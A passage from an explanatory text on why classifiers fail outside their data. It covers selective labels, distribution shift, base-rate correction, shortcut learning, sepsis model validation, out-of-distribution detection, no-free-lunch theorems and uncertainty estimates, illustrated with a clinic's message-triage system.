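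To get the children's interval down to 85% to 93%, the clinic needs about 200 urgent messages, which at a 5% base rate means collecting 4,000 messages about children. A small clinic may have to pool its data with others. Until then it can admit that it has no reliable figure for children and have a nurse read all of those messages. (A clinic that tests twenty groups should also expect about one of its 95% intervals to miss the true rate by chance, so one bad result calls for a second sample before anyone rebuilds the system.)

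After release, staff repeat the counts and the tests on fresh messages, perhaps every three months, because the patients and their medicines change.

### Cases nobody examined

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the cases in the data and the cases the system handles in use. The clinic's file comes from its online portal, so it contains nothing from patients who telephone. Suppose the system catches 90% of urgent portal messages but would catch only 70% of urgent phone calls that staff had typed up. With 500 urgent portal messages, the clinic's interval for the catch rate is 87% to 92%. With 50,000, the interval narrows to 89.7% to 90.3%, but the estimate is still about 20 percentage points too high for phone calls.

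Selective labels are a related problem, where the outcome is known only for cases someone chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether defendants fail to return only if the judge releases them, so nobody can check a program's advice to release the people the judge jailed. Arrest records have a similar fault. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods.

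Suppose the clinic's nurses follow up 2,000 of the week's 10,000 messages by phone and find that 400 were urgent. The other 8,000 have no recorded outcome, so from the records alone, the number of urgent messages could be anywhere from 400 to 8,400. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the general problem. If the person who chose the cases saw more than was recorded, the data may only narrow the result to a range. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

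The clinic can do better by phoning the patients who sent a random 400 of the 8,000 unexamined messages. If 5 of those messages are urgent, it can estimate that about 100 of the 8,000 are, with an interval of roughly 40 to 230. The clinic learns more about the unexamined messages from these 400 calls than from any number of extra calls to patients the nurses were already worried about.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that selective labels can also reverse a model's ranking. They studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for an invasive test, and some forms of the illness can leave the ECG looking normal.

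This example uses invented numbers to show how the reversal happens. Doctors see 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, of whom 50 are ill, and 1,000 with an abnormal ECG, of whom 250 are ill. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, they test 90% of those who are ill and 90% of those who aren't. They test patients with a normal ECG mainly when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test, so they test 45 of the 50 who are ill but only 95 of the 950 who aren't.

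| | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 45 of 140 (32%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means higher risk, which is true of those patients. It then ranks the untested patients, the ones a hospital would want it to screen, in reverse order of risk. In general, if doctors test a share $a$ of the patients whose illness the ECG cannot show and a share $b$ of the healthy ones, testing multiplies the odds of hidden illness by $a/b$ among tested patients and by $(1-a)/(1-b)$ among the rest. In the example, these factors are 9 and 1/9.

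Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in real records. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone the invasive test, to predict whether doctors would go on to open or bypass an artery. They measured performance with the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Among tested patients, the AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770. On 65,854 emergency visits without such a test, the same models had AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478 for predicting serious heart events within 30 days, so the patients they rated riskier tended to have fewer of these events.

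That comparison is not quite fair because the two groups have different outcomes. A second experiment is more convincing because it evaluated every model on the same untested American patients, using the same outcome. The researchers trained a separate model for each form of the illness on data from a Chinese hospital. Models for three kinds of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, a form that can occur without changes in the ECG, scored 0.310. The rate of serious events fell from 34.3% in the tenth of patients this model rated safest to 5.7% in the tenth it rated riskiest.

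Data from more tested patients would not have helped. In a simulation, the ranking still reversed when the researchers calculated the risk among tested patients exactly, with no error from limited data. Giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients didn't correct the ranking. Weighting worked only when it also used the information that doctors had used and the model had not. A clinic that wants to correct for its nurses' choices therefore has to record why they phoned each patient.

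De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is missing from the record. If nurses never phone about a certain kind of message, there are no examined messages of that kind to give more weight. Collecting a random sample is sometimes impossible too. After a cardiac arrest, doctors' treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed, and nobody can withhold or continue life support at random to improve a dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' opinions about what would have happened in place of the missing outcomes.

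### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases that developers used to train or test a system and the cases it processes in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) separates the main kinds by what changes and what stays the same. Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the true category.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In inputs ("covariate shift") | How common each kind of message is, $P(x)$ | The chance that a given message is urgent, $P(y\mid x)$ | A care home joins, and more messages concern falls |
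| In base rates ("prior probability shift") | The share of urgent messages, $P(y)$ | What urgent and non-urgent messages look like, $P(x\mid y)$ | A branch opens where fewer patients are seriously ill |
| In the relation between input and category ("concept shift") | The chance that a given message is urgent, $P(y\mid x)$ | Possibly everything visible in the inputs | A manufacturer recalls a drug, and "dizzy since my new tablets" becomes urgent |

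*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists "target shift", "global drift" and "label shift" as other names for base-rate shift.

An input shift looks harmless, since the right answer to each message stays the same. But a classifier that has seen few messages about falls may have learned the wrong answer to them, and now it gets many more. Staff can spot this shift by counting, without any new labels. They cannot spot the drug recall that way, because patients may write the same messages as before. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, make the general point that even a classifier that has learned its training distribution perfectly gives no measure of how far a new setting differs, unless someone has labelled cases from that setting. (Shift also undermines some formal guarantees about error rates, which come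 up again with the decision to abstain.)

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Base-rate shift is the easiest of the three to correct. If the clinic installs its system at the new branch, where only 1% of messages are urgent, the system will flag 585 of every 10,000 messages. Only 90 of those flags will be correct, which is the 15.4% from the first section.

The scores are now too high as well. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a message is urgent are the base-rate odds multiplied by how much likelier that message is to come from an urgent case than from a non-urgent one. If the second factor stays the same, a calibrated score $p$ from a place with base rate $b$ becomes a score $p'$ at a place with base rate $b'$ through

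$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Lowering the base rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the odds by $(1/99)/(1/19)$, or about 0.19. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.19 and the new score is 0.19/1.19, or about 0.16. For more than two categories, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one. The results must then be rescaled to add up to 1.

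The correction also affects the clinic's threshold. Staff had agreed to flag any message with at least a 5% chance of being urgent. At the branch, an uncorrected score of 5% means a true chance of 1%, so keeping the threshold at 5% would mean treating a missed urgent message as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 19 times. To keep to their agreement, staff at the branch would need to flag only messages with an uncorrected score of at least about 21.5%.

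The formula doesn't fix scores that were already wrong. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size after the correction. If the system gives 0.50 when the true chance is 0.33, the corrected score will be 0.16 instead of 0.09.

The correction also requires the new base rate, which the branch has to estimate. If staff label 1,000 random messages and find 10 urgent ones, the interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and a score of 0.50 could correct to anywhere from 9% to 26%.

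The bigger risk is assuming that urgent messages look the same in both places, and that non-urgent ones do too. The branch may have few urgent messages because a nearby emergency line takes the obvious cases, leaving the vague ones in the inbox. The system would then catch fewer than 90% of the branch's urgent messages, and adjusting for the base rate would not fix that. The branch can check for this by measuring sensitivity on its own messages, but at a 1% base rate it would have to label about 2,000 to get 20 urgent ones.

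### Features that predict the label only in the collected data

A classifier uses whatever helps it predict the labels it was given, including accidents of how people collected the data. Shortcut learning happens when a classifier relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but not in the cases it is later used on.

Suppose nurses at the clinic used to forward urgent messages to a doctor, and the archive kept the forwarded copies. "Fwd" appears on 480 of the 500 urgent messages and on 200 of the other 9,500. A model that learned only to look for "Fwd" would have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97.9%, both better than the clinic's actual system. Tests on data from the same archive would give the same figures. But the model would flag nothing in use, because new messages reach it before anybody forwards them.

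This shortcut is easy to find once someone suspects it. Staff can delete the letters and test again, or check whether the system misses nearly all of the 20 urgent messages that lack the letters. It is much harder to anticipate every accidental shortcut. Schubert and colleagues cite studies of chest X-ray models for pneumonia and COVID-19 as examples of associations that work where the developers built the model but fail elsewhere. The normal ECG in their own study is a less obvious shortcut because only the doctors' reasons for testing reveal it, not a stray mark.

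### Testing the system somewhere else

External validation means testing a finished system on cases from a place or period that its developers did not use. It can expose shortcuts and shifts that nobody anticipated. The best-known example in medicine is a test of a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 past stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic Systems, a large American seller of hospital software, had already installed the model at hundreds of hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

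Part of that gap comes from how sepsis was labelled, not from the change of hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but was based on a different definition.

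One hospital may also be unusual. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external tests.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They suggest that the first model's use of antibiotics as an input may have been one reason for its poor results. This would be a shortcut much like "Fwd", since an antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. The new version did better than the old one at every site, but not equally well everywhere:

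| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its flags are correct less often than Oregon's, mainly because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The cut-offs differ even though each site tuned the model on its own past patients before using it. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model locally.

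They also checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large differences beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. But the developer advises against relying on scores in the first hour when no blood count is available, and the patients left out for this reason made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also counts only patients for whom doctors ordered both antibiotics and a culture, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated are labeled as not having it.

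### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

No list covers every kind of case, so developers often add an out-of-distribution detector, which is meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data and pass them to a person. One common method flags an input when the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class is low. Another compares the input's features, which are the classifier's internal description of it, with those of the training cases and flags the input if they are too far apart.

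Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. A low top probability means that the classifier can't clearly assign the input to one of its known categories, which also happens with ordinary borderline cases. A classifier can also be confident about a kind of input that was absent from its training data. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the feature it uses to distinguish dogs from cats.

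Distance methods have a different weakness, because a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its training classes. The researchers trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then checked whether a distance method could identify pictures of dogs as new. The AUC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs. Bigger models and more data did not remove the underlying problem. The clinic's system could fail in the same way if its training messages all came from adults, because training would not have required it to learn what marks a message as being about a child.

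Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar cases from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error converges to the lowest achievable error as examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every familiar and unfamiliar source under consideration.

They prove that overlap makes this impossible. Suppose that an adult and a parent writing about a child can both send the message "fever and a stiff neck since last night", and that only adults' messages are familiar. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be a detector's error rate on familiar inputs, $R_{\text{out}}$ its error rate on unfamiliar ones, and $\alpha$ the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Its total error is

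$$R=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}+\alpha R_{\text{out}}.$$

Training provides no information about $\alpha$, so the detector has to do well for every value of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, accepting everything gives almost no errors, so a good detector needs an $R_{\text{in}}$ near zero. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, rejecting everything gives almost no errors, so it also needs an $R_{\text{out}}$ near zero. No detector can meet both requirements, because accepting the fever message is wrong for the parents and rejecting it is wrong for the adults.

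Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps between the examples, and an unfamiliar input could fall into a gap as easily as a familiar one. For detectors built on fully connected neural networks, they prove that the no-overlap case is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Messages of limited length meet that condition, but there are so many possible messages that this is of little practical help to a clinic. The results are more encouraging for images that differ clearly from the training set in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

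Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that this view is too pessimistic because it requires a single sample size that is large enough for every familiar source. They also consider a weaker standard, which requires the algorithm to succeed eventually but lets it use more examples for some sources than for others. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough by itself to guarantee success. But if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, the algorithm can succeed by accepting inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and rejecting all others. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. It rejects some familiar ones at first, but fewer as training examples accumulate.

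The rule depends on a distance that separates the two kinds of input, and the dog pictures show that a classifier's own features can separate them poorly. A suitable distance probably exists for a message in a language that the training data lacks. No distance can work for the fever message, because the adult and the parent sent the same words. The clinic's best remedy is to add a question to the portal form asking who the message is about. The answer removes the overlap, so the software can pass every message about a child to a nurse.

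### Language models

People who use a language model as a classifier usually can't count its training cases, because developers seldom publish the training text and there is too much of it to sort by hand. The clinic has to find gaps in the training data by testing the model, and it can guess where some of them are.

Rare facts are one likely gap in the training data. Common facts appear in many texts and rare ones in few or none, so a model will probably treat crushing chest pain as urgent but may fail to flag a mild fever that is dangerous with some rarely prescribed drug. Its answer may be equally fluent either way. The clinic can sort its test messages by how often the drug or condition appears in its own records, then compare the model's sensitivity on common and rare cases. This is only a rough guide, because a drug that is rare at this clinic may be common in the training text.

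The data may also include few examples of languages with little written material online. To check the model's performance in one of these languages, the clinic can have bilingual staff translate the same 200 urgent English messages. If the model flags 180 of the originals and 150 of the translations, different patients or illnesses can't explain the drop from 90% to 75%. The drop for real messages may well be larger, since careful translations are easier to read than hurried messages with misspellings and a few English words mixed in. Staff should add real messages in that language to the test as they arrive.

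The training text also ends at some date, the training cutoff. A drug recall after that date is a concept shift that the model can't account for unless someone puts the notice into its instructions or lets it search for current information. The clinic should then test the model on messages about the recalled drug, because it may not apply the notice. If test messages and their answers were online before the cutoff, the model may have learned the answers during training, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well it will classify next week's messages. Testing on messages that patients wrote after the cutoff avoids that problem.

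## Finding out what the model assumes

Every file has gaps, and the data alone don't determine how a classifier fills them. Many rules fit the same labelled cases but give different answers on others. Which of those rules a method learns depends on its model assumptions, also called its inductive bias.

### Many rules fit the same cases

Suppose staff record only whether a message mentions a fever, a new medicine and pain, which makes eight possible kinds of message. The file contains six of the kinds, all labelled "not urgent", because nobody has yet written about a fever and a new medicine together. Four rules fit this file perfectly:

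| Kind of message | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six kinds in the file | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| Fever and new medicine, no pain | Not urgent | Not urgent | Urgent | Urgent |
| Fever, new medicine and pain | Not urgent | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use the same construction in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, with bowls of oatmeal that are tasty or not. The file contains no evidence for choosing between rules 1 and 4. A doctor might well choose rule 4, since a fever after starting a medicine can be a sign of a dangerous reaction. A method that looks for the simplest rule would choose rule 1.

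The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in 1954 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

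The mention of a date in the definition of "grue" is not a good enough reason to reject the word. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue if examined before that date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that only some words are suitable for extending past patterns, and he tried to specify which ones.

Date-dependent rules are sometimes correct. When a manufacturer recalls a drug, as in the last section's example, the correct rule is that dizziness after taking it is not urgent before the recall but is urgent afterwards. A file collected before the recall fits that rule just as well as it fits the rule that such dizziness is never urgent.

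### The no-free-lunch theorem

Whatever an algorithm predicts for the two unseen kinds of message, it gets both right under one of the four rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth. Its average error across the four rules is one half, the same as guessing. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, now known as no-free-lunch theorems.

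Let $\mathcal D$ be a learning situation, meaning one possible way for labels to depend on inputs. Let $S$ be a sample of $n$ training cases from it, and $A(S)$ the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from that sample. If $\mathcal U$ gives every possible situation equal weight and there are two categories, then every algorithm has the same average error on inputs outside its sample:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D\sim\mathcal U,\;S\sim\mathcal D^n}\left[L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\right]=\tfrac12.$$

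Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on held-back cases, has no more formal justification than choosing the method that does worst. He restated the point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) with the example of two scientists who use different procedures, where there is no a priori basis for preferring either one's hypothesis.

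The conclusion depends on weighting all situations equally, which assumes that the label of each unseen kind of message is a fair coin toss, whatever the labels of the others. In such a world, no amount of data would help, so no method beats another. Wolpert responded that users must show that the real world favours their algorithm before they can claim a formal justification for it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify the equal weights because he proposed them. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning situations at all.

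A weaker claim holds without the equal weights. Any fixed procedure that builds a classifier from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Each procedure therefore needs an assumption that suits the problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is no objection to most standard methods, because the user supplies the assumption as a separate input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes a set of candidate rules $\mathcal F$ and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. If the $n$ training cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

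$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidate rules and 10,000 labelled messages, picking the rule with the fewest training errors gives a rule within 2.6 percentage points of the best in the set. By the same mathematics, picking the rule with the *most* training errors gives one within 2.6 points of the worst. So once the user has chosen the candidates, the first method is better justified than the second.

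This seems right, but the guarantee only covers how the chosen rule compares with the other candidates. If all million rules ignore the patient's age and age matters, the method will find nearly the best of a million poor rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of candidates needs its own justification, which leads back to the old problem of induction. They also note that method and assumption are hard to separate in deep neural networks, whose success researchers still can't explain well.

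A clinic that buys a neural network therefore can't look up the network's assumptions in a specification, but it can test for some of them. Staff write messages for which plausible rules would give different answers, such as one reporting a fever after a new medicine, and see which rule the system's answers match. A nurse then judges whether that rule is right. The same test works for a language model.

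### One patient belongs to many groups

A 70-year-old man writes to a clinic about a headache. In the clinic's records, 12% of messages from patients over 65 were urgent, but only 3% of messages about headaches were. With the clinic's 5% threshold, his message would be flagged based on his age but passed based on his headache. The records contain only four messages about headaches from patients over 65, too few to settle the question. None was urgent, which gives an interval of 0% to 49% for the share that are urgent.

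This is the reference class problem. One case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the data don't determine which group to use. Widening the group brings in people less like the patient, but narrowing it leaves too few cases to count, and eventually only the patient.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that in medicine, treating a patient's probability as a degree of belief doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief.

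Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people attending, 10 paid. Ten of those attending were Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% judged as an attendee, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Taken literally, these numbers prove that he paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians can't make up only ten payers unless one person is both, and only Alfred is. With eleven payers the puzzle works.)

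A classifier has the same problem because, as Roth and Tolbert point out, training a model amounts to finding groups of similar cases automatically. A decision tree does this explicitly. It splits patients by age or symptom until each one is in a group, then assigns them the frequency in that group. The man with the headache might get 12% if the clinic's tree splits on age first, but 3% if it splits on symptom first.

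### Counting one clue twice

Naive Bayes is a simple classification method that shows clearly how a wrong assumption can distort a score. It starts from the base-rate odds and multiplies them by a factor for each clue:

$$\frac{P(\text{urgent}\mid\text{clues})}{P(\text{not urgent}\mid\text{clues})}=\frac{P(\text{urgent})}{P(\text{not urgent})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{clue}_i\mid\text{urgent})}{P(\text{clue}_i\mid\text{not urgent})}.$$

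Multiplying is correct if the clues are independent within each category. Among urgent messages, for example, finding one clue must make the others no more or less likely. Suppose "chest" and "tight" always appear together, and each is nine times as common in urgent messages as in others. Starting from even odds, multiplying gives $9\times 9=81$ to 1, or 98.8%. The second word adds no information, so the right answer is 9 to 1, or 90%.

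The error can be much larger at the clinic's base rate. Suppose both words appear in 90 of the 500 urgent messages (18%) and in 190 of the other 9,500 (2%). Of the 280 messages with these words, 32% are urgent. But naive Bayes starts with odds of 1 to 19, multiplies them by 9 for each word, and gets a probability of 81%. A million more messages would make the 18% and the 2% more precise, but the model would still give 81%.

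An accuracy test might miss this, since the clinic would flag a message at either 32% or 81%. The harm comes when a nurse calls patients in order from the highest score and reaches these patients before others whose true risk is 60%.

Staff can check the independence assumption by counting. If the words were independent among urgent messages, 18% of the 90 messages with "chest", or about 16, would also contain "tight", but all 90 do. The clinic can merge the two words into one clue, or use logistic regression, which fits the weights of all the clues together and so can divide the weight between the two words. Logistic regression still assumes that each clue shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount whatever the other clues are.

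### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even after the clinic chooses a method, the same data can produce different models. Training a neural network, for example, involves random starting values and a random order of examples. Underspecification means that the data and method allow several models with similar test scores that behave differently on some cases. As a result, some people would get a different answer from another, equally accurate model, which is called predictive multiplicity.

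Test scores only loosely limit how much two models can disagree. Two versions of the clinic's system could each be 94.75% accurate, with 525 mistakes in 10,000 messages. They could disagree on anywhere from zero messages, if they make the same mistakes, to 1,050, if they have no mistakes in common.

To measure it, the clinic retrains the system, say, ten times with different random settings, keeps the versions with about the same sensitivity and specificity, and runs them all on the same week's messages. The results might be:

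| Versions that flag the message | Messages |
|---|---|
| All ten | 600 |
| Some but not all | 700 |
| None | 8,700 |

For 700 patients, the label depends on a random number that nobody at the clinic chose. Staff could send those patients' messages to a nurse. They should also repeat the test with versions trained on different samples of the file, because changing only the random settings doesn't show how much the labels depend on which messages the clinic happened to collect. A clinic that uses somebody else's language model usually can't retrain it, but it can compare two models that score equally well.

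Disagreement like this raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. Roth and Tolbert's example is a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted and sends nurses to visit those at highest risk. If two equally accurate models would choose different patients, the hospital needs a reason for using one model rather than the other.

Roth and Tolbert accept that ordinary training produces such models, but they argue that nobody has to live with large disagreements. Their procedure uses the disagreement itself as evidence:

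1. Take two models and find the cases where their scores differ by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$.
2. Divide these into cases where the first model scores higher and cases where the second does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare each model's average score in that group with the actual frequency. The two averages are more than $\epsilon$ apart, so at least one of them is wrong by more than $\epsilon/2$.
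4. Correct the scores of a model that is wrong, and repeat.

Suppose the clinic's two models differ on 1,000 of 10,000 messages, where their scores average 30% and 10%, and staff find that 12% of those 1,000 messages are urgent. The staff then lower the first model's scores for these messages by 18 percentage points on average. If they can subtract 0.18 from every score, the average squared error on these messages falls by $0.18^2$, or 0.0324, and the average over all 10,000 falls by a tenth of that. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least a fixed minimum, and the error can't go below zero, so the process has to stop.

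Roth and Tolbert estimate what it takes to reconcile two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1. Getting the models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. The number of labelled cases needed doesn't grow with the number of features or the complexity of the models.

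The argument is convincing about large disagreements, but someone would have to read and label 34,000 messages, which is more than the clinic receives in three weeks. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the procedure also doesn't give the 70-year-old with the headache a uniquely correct probability.

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A popular way to explain why a system is uncertain also uses retrained models, and it distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the available inputs are not enough to determine the category, as with the 1,000 identical messages about a tight chest in the first section. The remedy is to ask the patient another question. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that labeling more messages or improving the model could reduce.

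The usual method trains an ensemble, which is a set of $K$ models for the same task, and measures uncertainty by entropy. For a score $p$ the entropy in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the score is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. If the models' scores for a message are $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and their average is $\bar p$, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k}H(p_k)}_{\text{"aleatoric"}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H(p_k)}_{\text{"epistemic"}}.$$

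The "aleatoric" part is the average uncertainty of the individual models, and the "epistemic" part is the extra uncertainty that comes from their disagreement. With two models, three messages might look like this:

| Message | Model A | Model B | Total | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight chest | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare drug | 10% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
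| New kind of implant | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The average score is 50% for each message, so a user who saw only the average could not tell the messages apart. A user who also saw the breakdown would have reason to phone the patient with the tight chest and to collect more examples of messages about the implant. Researchers have relied heavily on methods of this kind, but the two parts may not measure what they are named for.

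### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the truth. The task was to predict a number, not a category. In one part of the input range, the true curve was hard to learn but the data had almost no noise. In the rest, the curve was simple but the noise was large.

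Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, all smoothed over the curve in much the same way in the difficult region. Each network also estimated the noise, but its estimate included its own error as well as random scatter, so it came out far too high. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low because the networks' predictions were so similar. A user would have blamed noisy data for errors that came from the model.

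The same thing can happen in classification. Suppose a drug's side effect is always urgent in young and old patients but never in middle-aged ones, and the clinic has 100 messages from each group, with ages spread evenly. A logistic regression whose log-odds can only rise or fall steadily with age can't represent this pattern. Its best fit gives every message a 67% chance of being urgent. Retraining it on the same messages gives 67% again, so the breakdown is 0.92 bits "aleatoric" and 0 bits "epistemic". Yet age completely determines urgency in this example, and a model with three age bands would make no errors.

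Bias, meaning systematic error in the model, can raise or lower the aleatoric estimate, depending on how the model is wrong. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that bias inflates the estimate, but naive Bayes with its duplicated clue makes it too low. Its score of 98.8% has an entropy of about 0.1 bits, while the correct 90% has 0.47 bits. In both examples the retrained models agree, so the ensemble does not reveal the error.

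The spread among the ten networks also left out part of the ordinary variation between models. To measure all of it, the researchers drew 20 fresh datasets from the same source and trained networks from 10 starting points on each. Predictions varied more across these networks than across the original ten, because the original ten all shared one dataset. Training each network on a resampled version of the data (a bootstrap) is meant to include this source of variation, but in the researchers' experiments it still gave too low an estimate.

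Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Their clearest demonstration of the problem is a toy experiment with one input, but they found the same faults with a real dataset. The lower bound is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, since two models can disagree by chance where ten would mostly agree.

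### What the two words mean

Part of the trouble is that researchers use the words in different ways. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven conflicting schools of thought. In one of its examples, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving a probability of 0 and the other 1, as with the implant message in the table. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models are still plausible, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar messages the file contains.

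Researchers also disagree about whether the 0.92 bits in the drug example are aleatoric. Some count any error that the best model *of the chosen type* would still make. By that definition the 0.92 bits are aleatoric, because more data wouldn't help a model that can only rise or fall with age. Others count only the uncertainty that no model could remove, which in this example is zero. A clinic that hears "irreducible" and stops looking for a better model has been misled by the first definition, even though the software computed the value correctly.

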